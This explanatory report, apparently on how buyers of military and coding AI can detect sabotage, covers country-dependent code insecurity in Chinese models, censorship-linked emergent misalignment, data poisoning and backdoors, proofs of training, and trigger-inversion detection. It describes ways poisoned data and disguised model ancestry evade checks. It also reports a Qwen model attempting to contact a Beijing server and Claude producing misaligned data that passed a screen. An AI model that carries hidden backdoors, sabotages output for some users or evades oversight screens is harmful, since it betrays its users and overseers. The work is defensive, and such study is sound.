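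A buyer also needs to distinguish a model that serves the buyer's own side worse from one that is bad for everybody. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) tested models in July without naming any customer. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last of 11, with flaws in half its answers, but Kimi-K2.6, also Chinese, beat several Western models. The average failure rate in Veracode's next round was 38%, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. In Luria's test, even the favoured Chinese contractor received a hackable application 59% of the time, so an American contractor would gain more from a better model than from equal treatment by this one.

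All three companies have a commercial interest in their findings. Booz Allen does government technology work and offers AI evaluation, which its report promotes while calling for a ban on the Chinese models. CrowdStrike sells protection for AI systems, and Hirundo sells the kind of retraining that closed the gap it measured. These interests are more a reason to seek replication than to dismiss the results. As of 1 November 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no outside replication of Hirundo's study and no response from the Qwen team.

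### From "worse for us" to "sabotaged against us"

Neither Booz Allen nor CrowdStrike presented its study as evidence of backdoors, though Luria describes both earlier studies as early evidence of them. Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor into code and says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Their publicity was less careful. Booz Allen (2026) announced that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which suggests concealment, and CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers called the issue a serious supply-chain threat, according to Cyber Daily. Fox News reported comparisons with "sleeper agents", another term for backdoored models, and found outside experts divided.

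To get from an unequal flaw rate to sabotage, an accuser needs four premises:

1. The gap is too large to be chance.
2. The customer's identity causes it, and not some other feature of the prompt.
3. It harms the customers whom the suspected saboteur would want to harm.
4. Someone trained the model to produce it for that purpose.

The score S, used earlier for satellite images, is about 2.2 for Luria's 70% and 59%, just outside the range of −2 to 2 that luck usually produces. It is also about 2.2 for CrowdStrike's Tibetan control system, if the rate with no customer named comes from 250 responses too. These scores would be moderate evidence if each company had made only one comparison. But CrowdStrike compared 120 phrases with its baseline, and luck alone would put five or six of them outside the range. The stronger evidence is that the significant results included Tibet, the Uyghurs and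 Falun Gong, which anyone familiar with Chinese censorship would have checked first.

Choosing one comparison in advance and running it again would settle whether the difference is due to chance. Testers need about 290 applications per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 59% and 70%, so Luria's 190 was somewhat low. Still, two companies using different methods found Qwen3-Coder worse for American government or defence work, and chance is unlikely to explain both results.

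A prompt can affect how secure the generated code is without naming a country. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) varied the instructions to a coding agent built on an American model, GPT-5.6-Terra. Detailed technical instructions made the agent follow the specification more literally and left it less room to use its own judgement about security.

Some of Booz Allen's tests are open to this objection. Its neutral persona is a senior software engineer told to build the project. Its American persona works on classified systems, faces rigorous security review, follows named standards and takes pride in "hardened" code. If the two personas produce different programs, nationality is only one of several possible causes. The 130% figure largely avoids this problem because it came from the short phrase about a federal agency, though a model might still build something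 more elaborate, with more places for flaws, for a government than when no client is named. Claude's score fell with the same phrase, which is evidence that the wording doesn't degrade every model's code. Luria's test is the cleanest of the three because its two prompts differ only in the contractor's nationality.

The customers named in Booz Allen's test include a Chinese central government agency, but its headline comparison leaves that agency out. If Qwen3-Coder's score rises just as much for the agency, the model is worse for governments in general, and the accusation that it singles out Americans fails. Luria's comparison with a Chinese contractor makes this less likely for defence work. A further test should add Indian, Brazilian and French contractors, since the cause is probably different if the model is equally poor for all foreigners than if it singles out Americans.

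The accusation is weakest on intent, because ordinary censorship training could produce the same gap. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train models to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that a model trained this way learns to link words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and so does worse work when they appear. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones.

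A conflict between a rule and a request could lead a model to write poor code without any plan to harm the customer, and records of the models' intermediate reasoning offer some support for this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive and drafting a full technical plan. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax was asked for air-defence and missile-telemetry code, with no country named in its system prompt. It cited a rule against military work but wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that do not exist.

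Booz Allen's evidence on refusals also suggests censorship, though the company overstates it. Its testers wrote matching requests about China and Russia, such as detecting hackers from each country. The appendix reports that every Chinese developer's model always refused the requests about China and accepted those about Russia. Yet by the company's own figures, the average refusal rate on China-related tasks for the US government ranged from 80% for MiniMax to 8% for DeepSeek.

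Luria's retraining experiment is the most direct test so far. If removing political alignment also removes the security gap, the two are probably connected. But any retraining might shrink a small gap, and a gap partly due to chance would tend to shrink in a second sample anyway. The missing control is a copy of Qwen3-Coder retrained just as heavily on something unrelated to politics. If that copy kept the gap and the depoliticised copy lost it, the censorship explanation would be much stronger.

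The American laboratory Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B on about 53 million tokens and cut propaganda in its answers from 22% to 1%, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. The laboratory concluded that developers had added the political training late and lightly. Researchers could now run a similar experiment by giving the paired coding test to the original and retrained models.

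The gap might instead come from associations in the original training data rather than from political training. Habits that a model learns this way can look sinister. In October 2026, during a security test by the Canadian company Cohere, another Qwen model tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. Testing the base model before any political fine-tuning would help show where the coding gap comes from. If the base model already has the gap, the earlier data probably caused it, although a saboteur could have poisoned those data too.

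Deliberate sabotage would probably leave a different pattern. The planted triggers in the TrojAI programme worked nearly every time, whereas the applications Qwen3-Coder wrote were hackable 70% of the time for one contractor and 59% for the other. A saboteur would also want a predictable flaw that others would overlook, but any competent criminal can exploit an application that shows every user's secrets. So testers should look at which flaws appear as well as how many. A rare flaw that recurs only in code for one country would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than a general decline.

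Those who suspect sabotage can reply that common flaws are easy to deny, and that a modest increase in them is valuable to an intelligence service with thousands of applications to target. This is a fair point about motive, but it makes the sabotage theory compatible with almost any result, and the published evidence fits censorship training better.

### A paired test for air defence

A coding assistant can respond to a customer's name because it processes text. A network like Palmas's receives only numbers, without the name of the country it is defending. But map coordinates, the mix of interceptor batteries or the characteristics of the radar can still reveal the country. The attacker's identity also matters, because a supplier's government might care more about whether the incoming missile belongs to one of its allies than about who owns the model.

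Political bias has already carried over into models that make decisions. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), another Hirundo study, covers small models that decide what a larger AI system may answer or do. The study used 496 matched pairs of requests and scored how much a model thought each request should be restricted, on a 100-point scale. A model from the American company Perplexity scored requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places, while an OpenAI model showed almost no difference. Leybovich traces the bias to the Qwen base model rather than the vendors' own data. An honest air-defence supplier that built its product on somebody else's language model could pass on a bias in the same way.

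The ministry could test its own model by simulating 2,000 varied raids and making a copy of each at another country's coordinates. The copy would move every battery, defended site and incoming object but keep all distances, speeds and timings the same. For a language model, the copy would also change the country's name in the prompt. In a separate set of pairs, the ministry would keep the location and change only the missile's recorded type, from the neighbour's missile to a different country's missile with the same performance.

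Scoring is easier than with code, because nobody has to judge whether a program is secure. The ministry decides beforehand what counts as a failure, such as ranking the most dangerous object below third place. A simple network normally gives the same answer to the same raid, so the ministry has to vary the raids. With a language model, whose answers can change between runs, it also has to run each raid several times.

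Pairs in which both versions fail reveal a general weakness. Evidence of unequal treatment comes only from pairs in which one version fails and the other does not:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of raids that fail only in the ministry's version, and c is the number that fail only in the twin. If identity makes no difference, z will rarely fall outside −2 to 2. Suppose 40 raids fail in both versions, 45 only in the ministry's and 15 only in the twin. Then z is 30 ÷ √60, or about 3.9, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

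A model may serve some countries worse for an innocent reason: a supplier that trained it on its own radar data will probably have a model that works best at home. The ministry should therefore test the model on several other countries whose territory and equipment were as unfamiliar to the supplier as the ministry's own. If the model is equally poor for all of them, it lacks data, but if it is poor only for the ministry's country, the supplier has more to explain. The test should also include swaps between two invented countries, to show how much the rankings move when nothing politically relevant has changed.

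The same technique could show whether the model ranks a cruise missile lower because it comes from the north-east. The ministry would rotate an entire raid, including its own batteries and sites, so that only the compass direction changed. If the missile then fell down the list, the direction would be the cause. The test would work only if the raid included that type of missile flying low.

A supplier that prepares a separate copy for each customer does not need any of this. It can train the ministry's copy to perform worse in every raid, wherever it takes place, and the paired test will show no gap. Only a comparison with other countries' copies would reveal the difference, and those countries would have to be willing to share them.

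## Showing what a model was trained on

A supplier that trained a worse copy of a model for one customer would have to omit that training from its records or misdescribe it. Evidence about training can therefore expose things that no simulated raid will, if the ministry can check it. It ranges from a typed list of datasets to a cryptographic proof, and the list is far easier to get.

### Lists and signatures

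The simplest evidence is a written description of the data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest that gives each source's version and origin, a checksum of its contents, how much of it the developers used and how they processed it before training. The coalition, an industry group, also wants a tamper-proof record of the mixture, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. For an air defence model, the record would show how often each kind of raid appears in the data. A supplier could weaken the model against low-flying cruise missiles by including fewer examples of them, without falsifying any records.

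A bill of materials does the same job for a whole product, listing the components of a piece of software much as a label lists ingredients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published detailed guidance for AI, which its cybersecurity agencies wrote with the European Commission. The entry for each model covers how its makers produced the weights, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* reports that the entry for each dataset covers its origin, possible biases and sensitivity, and that the agencies do not consider such a list sufficient on its own.

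CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) followed two months later. It sets a baseline for all software and has no fields specific to AI, but two of its changes would help a weapons buyer. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* explains that an SBOM must now include components of components, to any depth, and that its author must separate what it does not know from what it is withholding. An air-defence supplier that built on another company's base model may honestly have to write "unknown" beside that model's training data. If it writes "withheld", the ministry knows that the supplier has information it could negotiate to see.

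Both kinds of list rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the supplier combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

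The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model's weights while they are stored between stages of training. Signing every saved copy, and checking the signature before the next stage begins, would expose the change. But if the weights already contained a backdoor when the supplier signed them, checking the signature would not reveal it.

A signed list has the same limitation. *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CISA's baseline includes a signature so that recipients can tell whether a list is genuine and unaltered, but that checking its accuracy goes beyond the minimum elements. A malicious supplier can sign a false list, and even an accurate list signed by an honest supplier will show a poisoned dataset under its ordinary name.

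Hashes make it easy to compare separate copies of a model. Two countries that bought the same air-defence model can compare the hashes of their weights files without showing each other the models. Matching hashes mean the files are identical. Different hashes are harder to interpret, since the supplier may have adapted each copy to the customer's own radar, but they give both countries a reason to ask the supplier why the copies differ.

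### Foreign models in domestic products

A company can download a foreign base model, fine-tune it and sell the result under its own name. The American decision model described earlier inherited its bias about China from Alibaba's Qwen in this way. A ministry that bought from a domestic supplier to avoid foreign influence could get a backdoor the same way.

The base model also affects what training data can do, because a model can pick up another model's habits from output unrelated to those habits if both share a base model. Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic found that misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developers' intentions, could spread this way through data that looked harmless. An inspector who finds nothing wrong with a fine-tuning dataset therefore still needs to know which base model the supplier used, and whether another model built on it wrote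 any of the data.

A bill of materials should name the base model, but a supplier competing for a contract that favours domestic technology has a motive to omit it. Comparing weights can help reveal the omission. Developers who train from scratch start with random numbers, so two models trained independently have largely unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If the supplier's model has the same layout as a public base model, analysts can calculate the correlation between corresponding weights, which will be near 1 if the supplier's model is a lightly altered version of the base model and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

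A supplier can disguise a model derived from another by reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections. This changes the file but none of the model's outputs. A layer of only 64 units has about 10^89 possible orders, so analysts would have to match up units that respond to the same inputs before comparing the two models. Heavy retraining would further obscure the resemblance.

If the ministry can only query the model, it can compare the model's answers with those of candidate base models instead. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests that identify a model's family from its behaviour. Both kinds of comparison require a candidate, so neither would identify a base model that a foreign company supplied privately.

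A domestic company might also train a new network from random weights to imitate a foreign model's recommendations. Its weights would not resemble the foreign model's, because the foreign influence came in through the data. Based on the fellows' results, a hidden preference carried by unrelated data would probably not transfer to a different base model. But the new network could easily learn a habit that is plainly visible in the recommendations, such as ranking one missile low.

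### Inspecting the data

If the supplier hands over its training data, the ministry can search it for poisoned records. Reading random samples is very unlikely to find a few hundred of them among millions, so analysts use the trained model to narrow the search. Poisoned records that look ordinary to a reader may produce unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations.

One such method looks for "spectral signatures". The analysts take every track labelled "bird", run each through the model and save the values that one of the later layers produces, so that each track becomes a long list of numbers. They find the average list, then the direction in which the lists vary most around it, and score each track:

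score = [(a − m) · v]²

Here a is the track's list, m is the average for all birds, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The dot product measures how far the track lies from the average along v. If an attacker labelled missiles as birds and gave them a trigger, the model may have learned to react strongly to the trigger. The poisoned tracks would then lie far out in one direction and get the highest scores. Engineers remove the highest-scoring tracks and retrain the model.

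A second technique, activation clustering, uses the same lists but sorts each label's records into two groups. The groups are often similar in size when the label is clean, but a poisoned label may produce a small, tight group that an analyst can examine by hand.

The success of either method depends on how concentrated the poison is. Suppose a fraction f of the tracks is poisoned and lies d standard deviations from the rest in some direction. If the clean tracks have a variance of 1 in that direction, the poisoned tracks add f(1 − f)d². When 250 of 5,000 bird tracks are poisoned, f is 5%, and a separation of 4.6 standard deviations doubles the variance. If the same 250 are spread through 5 million records with one label, doubling it takes a separation of about 141 standard deviations. At any plausible distance, natural differences between clean records would hide the poisoned ones.

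Harmless subgroups also cause false alarms. Seabirds, for example, may form a small, tight group among the birds because most of the radars were inland. An attacker who knows the method can choose poisoned records that resemble clean ones inside the model. Both methods compare records that share a label, so they are not easily applied to the documents that train a language model or to raids in a simulator. Neither can detect that someone has deleted records from a dataset, such as 4,000 tracks of a strike aircraft.

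For text, developers can have another language model screen the data, but this can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They let Claude practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

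The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. The screen is one of several defences at the company, which never deployed the resulting models. The experiment also provides little evidence about radar tracks, which cannot be disguised as fiction. For a ministry buying a language model, what matters most is that the attacker could practise against the screen. A malicious supplier can do the same with any screening tool it can obtain, so a ministry gains from keeping its own tool secret. An outsider who slips a few documents into an honest supplier's data may never learn whether they passed, which makes them much harder to improve.

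Even a perfect screen would leave the ministry with only the supplier's word that it trained on the data it handed over.

### Committing, logging and replaying

Closing that gap takes a proof of training, meaning evidence, checkable by an outsider, that particular weights came from declared data and steps. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Before training, the supplier hashes its data, starting weights and training program, and gives the hashes to the ministry. It has now committed itself to them without revealing them.
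2. During training, it logs every update to the weights. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before the update, the batch of data used and the weights afterwards. It also contains the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can later insert or remove an update without breaking the rest of the log.
3. Someone whom the ministry trusts picks updates at random and replays them, starting from the same weights and data, to see whether they give the logged result.
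4. The ministry checks that the last entry matches the weights it received.

The supplier would normally commit to the data using a Merkle tree. The supplier hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It can later show that a particular record belongs to the committed dataset by revealing that record and a short list of hashes, about 23 for a dataset of 5 million records. The other records stay private.

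Replaying every update would mean repeating the whole training run. Random sampling is cheaper, and the chance that it catches a cheat is:

chance of catching at least one false step = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here k is the number of false steps and p is the probability of replaying any given step. The formula assumes that the supplier cannot predict the choice and that replaying a false step always exposes it. If the ministry's agent replays 1% of steps, the chances are:

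| False steps (k) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

Raising p to 10% brings the number of false steps needed for a 95% chance down to 29.

The first row is the most worrying. A supplier could train a backdoored model in secret, start an honest training run for show, swap in the secret weights at one step and continue honestly from there. A 1% sample of steps would miss the one false step 99 times out of 100. The ministry therefore needs a check that takes little compute and covers every step, with replay as a backstop. It should also replay the last few steps in every case, because no later training would gradually remove a change made there.

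In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, tackled this swap, which they call "gluing". They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a copy of the weights every 1,000. Where they glued one run to another, the weights jumped much further than usual between two copies. A cheat could hide the jump by inventing copies in between, so they added a test based on memory. A model briefly does better on data that it has just seen:

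memorisation = average error on unseen records − error on this record

In a genuine training run, the model's memorisation of each batch of data peaks in the next copy saved after training on that batch. The invented copies had no such peak. Checking 1% of the data this way would increase the computing needed for training by about 1.3%.

Choi and colleagues also guard against a supplier that trains on one dataset and later constructs an innocent-looking one to explain the same weights. They calculate a seed, the number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices, from the hashes of all the training records. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record gives a different order, which will not match the pattern of memorisation in the saved copies.

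The method was weakest at detecting secretly added data, because a verifier can test whether a model remembers a record only if the verifier has that record. When the researchers secretly added 50% more data to one stretch of training, the memory test did not detect it, although the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount. The researchers acknowledge that a small addition would go undetected and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the method could catch large lies about training data but would miss the small addition that a weapons buyer fears most.

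### Logging every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log every update instead of every thousandth. Their method covers both undeclared additions and false claims to have left data out. Saving billions of weights each time would be far too slow, so they project the weights onto a fixed set of random directions and save a hash of the result as a compact fingerprint. To keep the same fingerprint, a tampered model must differ from the original in a great many weights, which makes the tampering easier to see on replay.

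They tested the fingerprint by attacking it. Starting from an honestly trained model with 100 million weights, they tried to change its behaviour on chosen texts while keeping both its ordinary behaviour and the fingerprint the same. The fingerprint exposed every attempt they report. In other tests, they swapped, added or removed training data, then checked for tampering by replaying 1% of updates. They detected it almost every time when the amount of data changed was at least what earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning.

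In those tests, the false data was spread evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. By the formula above, an attacker who packed it into two or three updates would do far better. The tests do not show whether such a short burst could plant a lasting backdoor.

With this method, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures are for training split across two processors, which can do much of the extra work while waiting for each other. Earlier systems that proved every step cryptographically managed roughly one update a second for a model with 10 million weights.

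The supplier's computers replay updates during training. To check the log afterwards, the ministry needs the starting weights but only an ordinary processor. It also has to trust the small program that chooses which updates to replay and signs the log, because that program runs on the supplier's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the supplier cannot forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. That assumption seems reasonable for their intended use, which is researchers comparing results on a public leaderboard, but a supplier backed by an intelligence service has the skills and time to reverse-engineer the program.

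### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

Attestation replaces the scrambled program with a signature from the processor. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both of which can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software when it starts. The software then hashes the data and settings, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights. The processor signs all these hashes together, and the buyer checks the signature against reference values from the two manufacturers.

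Because the whole run takes place in the sealed area, nobody has to replay a sample, and the formula for k false steps no longer applies. The difficulty is the data, which is often too big to fit inside. If it stays on an ordinary disk, the supplier could show one record to the hashing program and substitute another when training begins. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the training program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results:

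fingerprint = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × …

The multiplication uses arithmetic that keeps the result to a fixed length. Training programs read records in random order, but the order doesn't affect the product. Including each record's position exposes a supplier that returns a different record from the one requested.

These measurements added less than 11% to the time common operations took on the sealed machine, but they could slow data preparation much more. Calculating statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the books stayed on disk. In its tests, the team trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights.

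Attestation also helps expose a model's hidden ancestry, because the signed evidence for fine-tuning includes the hash of the base model. A supplier that started from a foreign model therefore cannot claim to have used a domestic one. The ministry can link this evidence to similar evidence about how the supplier prepared the data and tested the result. If the base model's maker provided no attestation, as will usually be the case today, the evidence goes back no further than that model.

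The design protects against a dishonest machine owner who attacks through software. It does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the connections to the memory, or attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or other side effects. That may be a fair compromise in a rented data centre, but a malicious arms supplier may own the building and have months alone with the hardware. Training at a site guarded by the ministry or a neutral party would reduce this risk.

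The ministry also has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. If it buys the model from an American supplier, the chip makers and the model maker answer to the same government.

### Proving it without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A supplier could use one to prove that it followed its declared training procedure while keeping the procedure itself a commercial secret.

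In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published a design for doing this with the largest models. The trainer begins by publishing a commitment:

commitment = H(H(procedure) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(starting weights))

H is a hash, "root" is the final hash of a Merkle tree, and ‖ means joining strings. An auditor then picks random records from the committed data, and the trainer proves that it ran one full training step on them, which ties the commitment to real computation. As training continues, the trainer publishes hashes of the model's intermediate calculations, while a device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between the trainer's computers. Without those independent hashes, the trainer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.

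The auditor can later challenge any step and have the trainer prove randomly chosen numbers from it. If an error affected 1% of the numbers, the chance of missing it after checking 4,605 of them would be 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. The formula is the same as for replay, and this check also tends to miss rare deviations. If only one number in 100,000 were affected, the same check would catch the deviation less than 5% of the time.

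Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training. These are projections, as nobody has built the system yet. The design requires every calculation to be exactly repeatable, but processors working in parallel normally add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. Thirteen problems remain open. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof, for a model with at least a million weights, of the step that calculates how to adjust them. If that is impossible, the protocol itself would need to be rethought.

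The drone-defence network described earlier has far fewer than a million weights, but it was trained by reinforcement learning, which the design does not yet cover. The 2023 method does not cover it either, because the training data does not exist until the model starts acting in the simulator. The developer of a small system could commit to the simulator, the reward and the random seed instead of a dataset. If the software is exactly repeatable, those three and the starting weights determine every simulated raid, so an auditor could replay any raid.

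### When the declared data is the problem

Even if all this works perfectly, the ministry will know only that its weights came from the declared data, starting weights and program, not whether the data was benign. If the dataset contained 250 doctored tracks when the supplier committed to it, the proof would only confirm that the model was trained on them.

A malicious supplier that understands this does not need to falsify the proof. It can list the doctored tracks as "coastal radar, spring exercises", hash them with the rest and train exactly as promised. It can also put the backdoor in the reward, as the TrojAI team did when it reversed the reward for its simulated vehicle. The proof does prevent the supplier from editing the weights directly or adding undeclared data. Whatever it used instead is in a fixed record that investigators can examine after a failure.

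The training record is useful only if someone can read it. A reviewer with access to the training program might well notice a reward that changes sign when drones fly in formation. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the program and data secret, so the ministry may have conclusive evidence that the supplier followed a certain procedure, but no outsider will have checked that procedure for a backdoor. If the buyer suspects the supplier itself, the proof becomes less useful as the supplier hides more.

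As a partial answer, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the trainer could also prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts records into acceptable and suspect, flags less than a set share of the data. This would prove something about the data's content, but the proof would be only as good as the classifier, and a supplier can practise against a public classifier as Claude did against its screen. Small amounts of poison would also get through because the design estimates the flagged share from a sample. With the kind of statistical bound it uses, a sample of 100,000 records would give that share only to within about 0.4 percentage points, whereas 250 poisoned records in 5 million would be 0.005% of the data.

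When an honest supplier's data has been poisoned, the proof is accurate but doesn't help until the poisoning is discovered. If a radar-data broker turns out to have been compromised, for example, the ministry can use the proof to check whether its model was trained on any of the broker's records, without relying on the supplier's memory or goodwill.

An honest supplier with a flawed model would also pass. If the model misses a certain strike aircraft, the proof could show that a particular track of that aircraft was not in the training data, but not whether the supplier had deleted such tracks, or why.

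So the proof is most valuable when the ministry already has grounds to trust the data. If its own air force recorded the tracks and its own analysts checked them, evidence that the supplier used only those tracks gives the ministry reason to trust the finished model too. Akgül and colleagues are blunter, calling verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

### What the ministry must arrange first

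A supplier has to make its commitments before training begins. If the ministry asks for proof after choosing a finished model, there may be no log of updates, and the supplier may not know the order of the training data. Statistical tests on the finished weights are a poor substitute because, according to Akgül and colleagues, they cannot reliably confirm or refute that a model learned from a particular record.

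The ministry could pay for a new training run, with the commitments made in advance. That is realistic for a specialised network of the size Palmas trained. With a large language model, another company has usually already done the expensive pre-training, so the new evidence would cover only the fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues begin with pre-training because every later version of a model inherits from it.

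For a small network, the ministry can also use a much older method, which is to have its own engineers repeat the training on its own computers with the supplier's data, simulator and program. Choi and colleagues dismiss complete repetition as too expensive for a government that has to check every AI developer, but a ministry buying one modest air-defence model has only that model to check. It would not need a scrambled program on the supplier's machine or a signature from a foreign chip. Its engineers would still have to read the reward and examine the tracks, and the supplier would have to agree to share both.

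## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

If the supplier won't share its data, simulator and training program, the ministry cannot repeat the training and has to search the model's weights for a backdoor. Engineers do this in two main ways. In weight analysis, they look for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights. In trigger inversion, they work backwards from the model to find an input that would activate the hidden behaviour.

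Most of the evidence on both comes from the TrojAI programme, which IARPA announced in 2019 and concluded with a final report in January 2026. Its purpose was to help organisations that, like the ministry, acquire models from outside and can see little or none of the training data.

### Statistical traces in the weights

No single weight looks malicious, so weight analysis relies on comparison. Engineers collect many models built for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors they planted themselves. They then train a classifier, a much simpler program, to tell the two groups apart, and run it on the suspect model.

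The classifier works from summaries of the weights. For each layer, one TrojAI team calculated the smallest and largest weights, the average, the spread and several measures of overall size. It also calculated the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A layer that has learned to react sharply to a trigger may have unusual singular values. An attacker can't hide them by reordering the units in the layer, because reordering leaves the singular values unchanged.

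The method is fast because the classifier never has to run the suspect model. In one round of malware detectors, the team assessed every model in about ten minutes.

Weight analysis works best on small networks. When Reese and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with the same type of trigger, detection got worse as the models grew. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one has to change a few weights a lot. A backdoor is especially easy to hide in a large network with a simple task, because the network hardly needs most of its weights. The comparison is imperfect because larger models also give the classifier more statistics to analyze, so it needs more examples to learn from.

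The ministry's practical difficulty is getting the collection of models. A national laboratory could probably afford to train several hundred networks of the size Palmas trained, if it had a simulator and knew the supplier's architecture. The resulting classifier would recognise the kinds of backdoor that the laboratory's engineers had thought to plant.

Nobody can search a large language model for a backdoor from scratch. Fine-tuned models are easier to search, because engineers who have the original model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones and examine only the difference.

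### Working backwards to a trigger

To make an image model mistake every picture for the same thing, an outsider normally has to change a large part of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor, adding one small patch to each is enough.

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, turns this into a search. For each answer the model can give, a program looks for the smallest patch that produces that answer on every picture. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new pixels, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

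altered picture = (1 − m) × original + m × Δ

Using a set of clean pictures, the program adjusts m and Δ to make this total as small as possible:

classification loss + λ × |m|

The classification loss is high when the model fails to give the chosen answer. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its numbers, and λ sets how heavily size counts. If λ is 0.01, a patch of size 40 with a loss of 0.01 has a total of 0.41, while a patch of size 9 with a loss of 0.05 has a total of 0.14. The program chooses the smaller patch even though it works slightly less well.

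The search produces a patch for every answer, clean model or not, so the sizes mean something only in comparison. Suppose the ministry also buys a camera model that sorts aircraft into seven types, and the smallest patches have sizes of 38, 40, 41, 42, 44, 46 and 9. The median is 41. The distances from it are 3, 1, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 32, and the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 3. The outlier test is:

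anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. For the patch of size 9, the index is 32 ÷ 4.45, or about 7.2. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small patch as suspicious if its index is above 2, so it would flag this one. If this patch makes the model answer "airliner", an enemy might paint a similar one on a bomber.

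The test assumes that few of the model's possible answers have a backdoor. If an attacker planted backdoors for most of the seven types, small patches would be normal and none would stand out.

The air-defence model needs a different search, because an enemy cannot paint anything on the radar data. Engineers would look for the smallest change of flight path that sends a missile to the bottom of the list, considering only paths the missile can fly. They could repeat this for every type of missile and compare the results. If a turn of 5 degrees is enough for one type and every other type needs at least 40, the ministry has found a weakness, though it could be a natural trojan that nobody planted.

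People can look at a recovered trigger, unlike the score from a weight classifier, but they don't always recognise what they see. In a 2024 competition, contestants recovered triggers from an image model, and the organisers asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. TrojAI researchers entered a method that used generative AI to clean up the recovered patches. From these patches, 92% of people recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin, which is lower than the rate expected from random guessing.

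Language models are much harder to invert. A program can improve a patch by changing its pixels a little at a time, but it can't change words in such small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. The model also has no short list of answers to test one by one.

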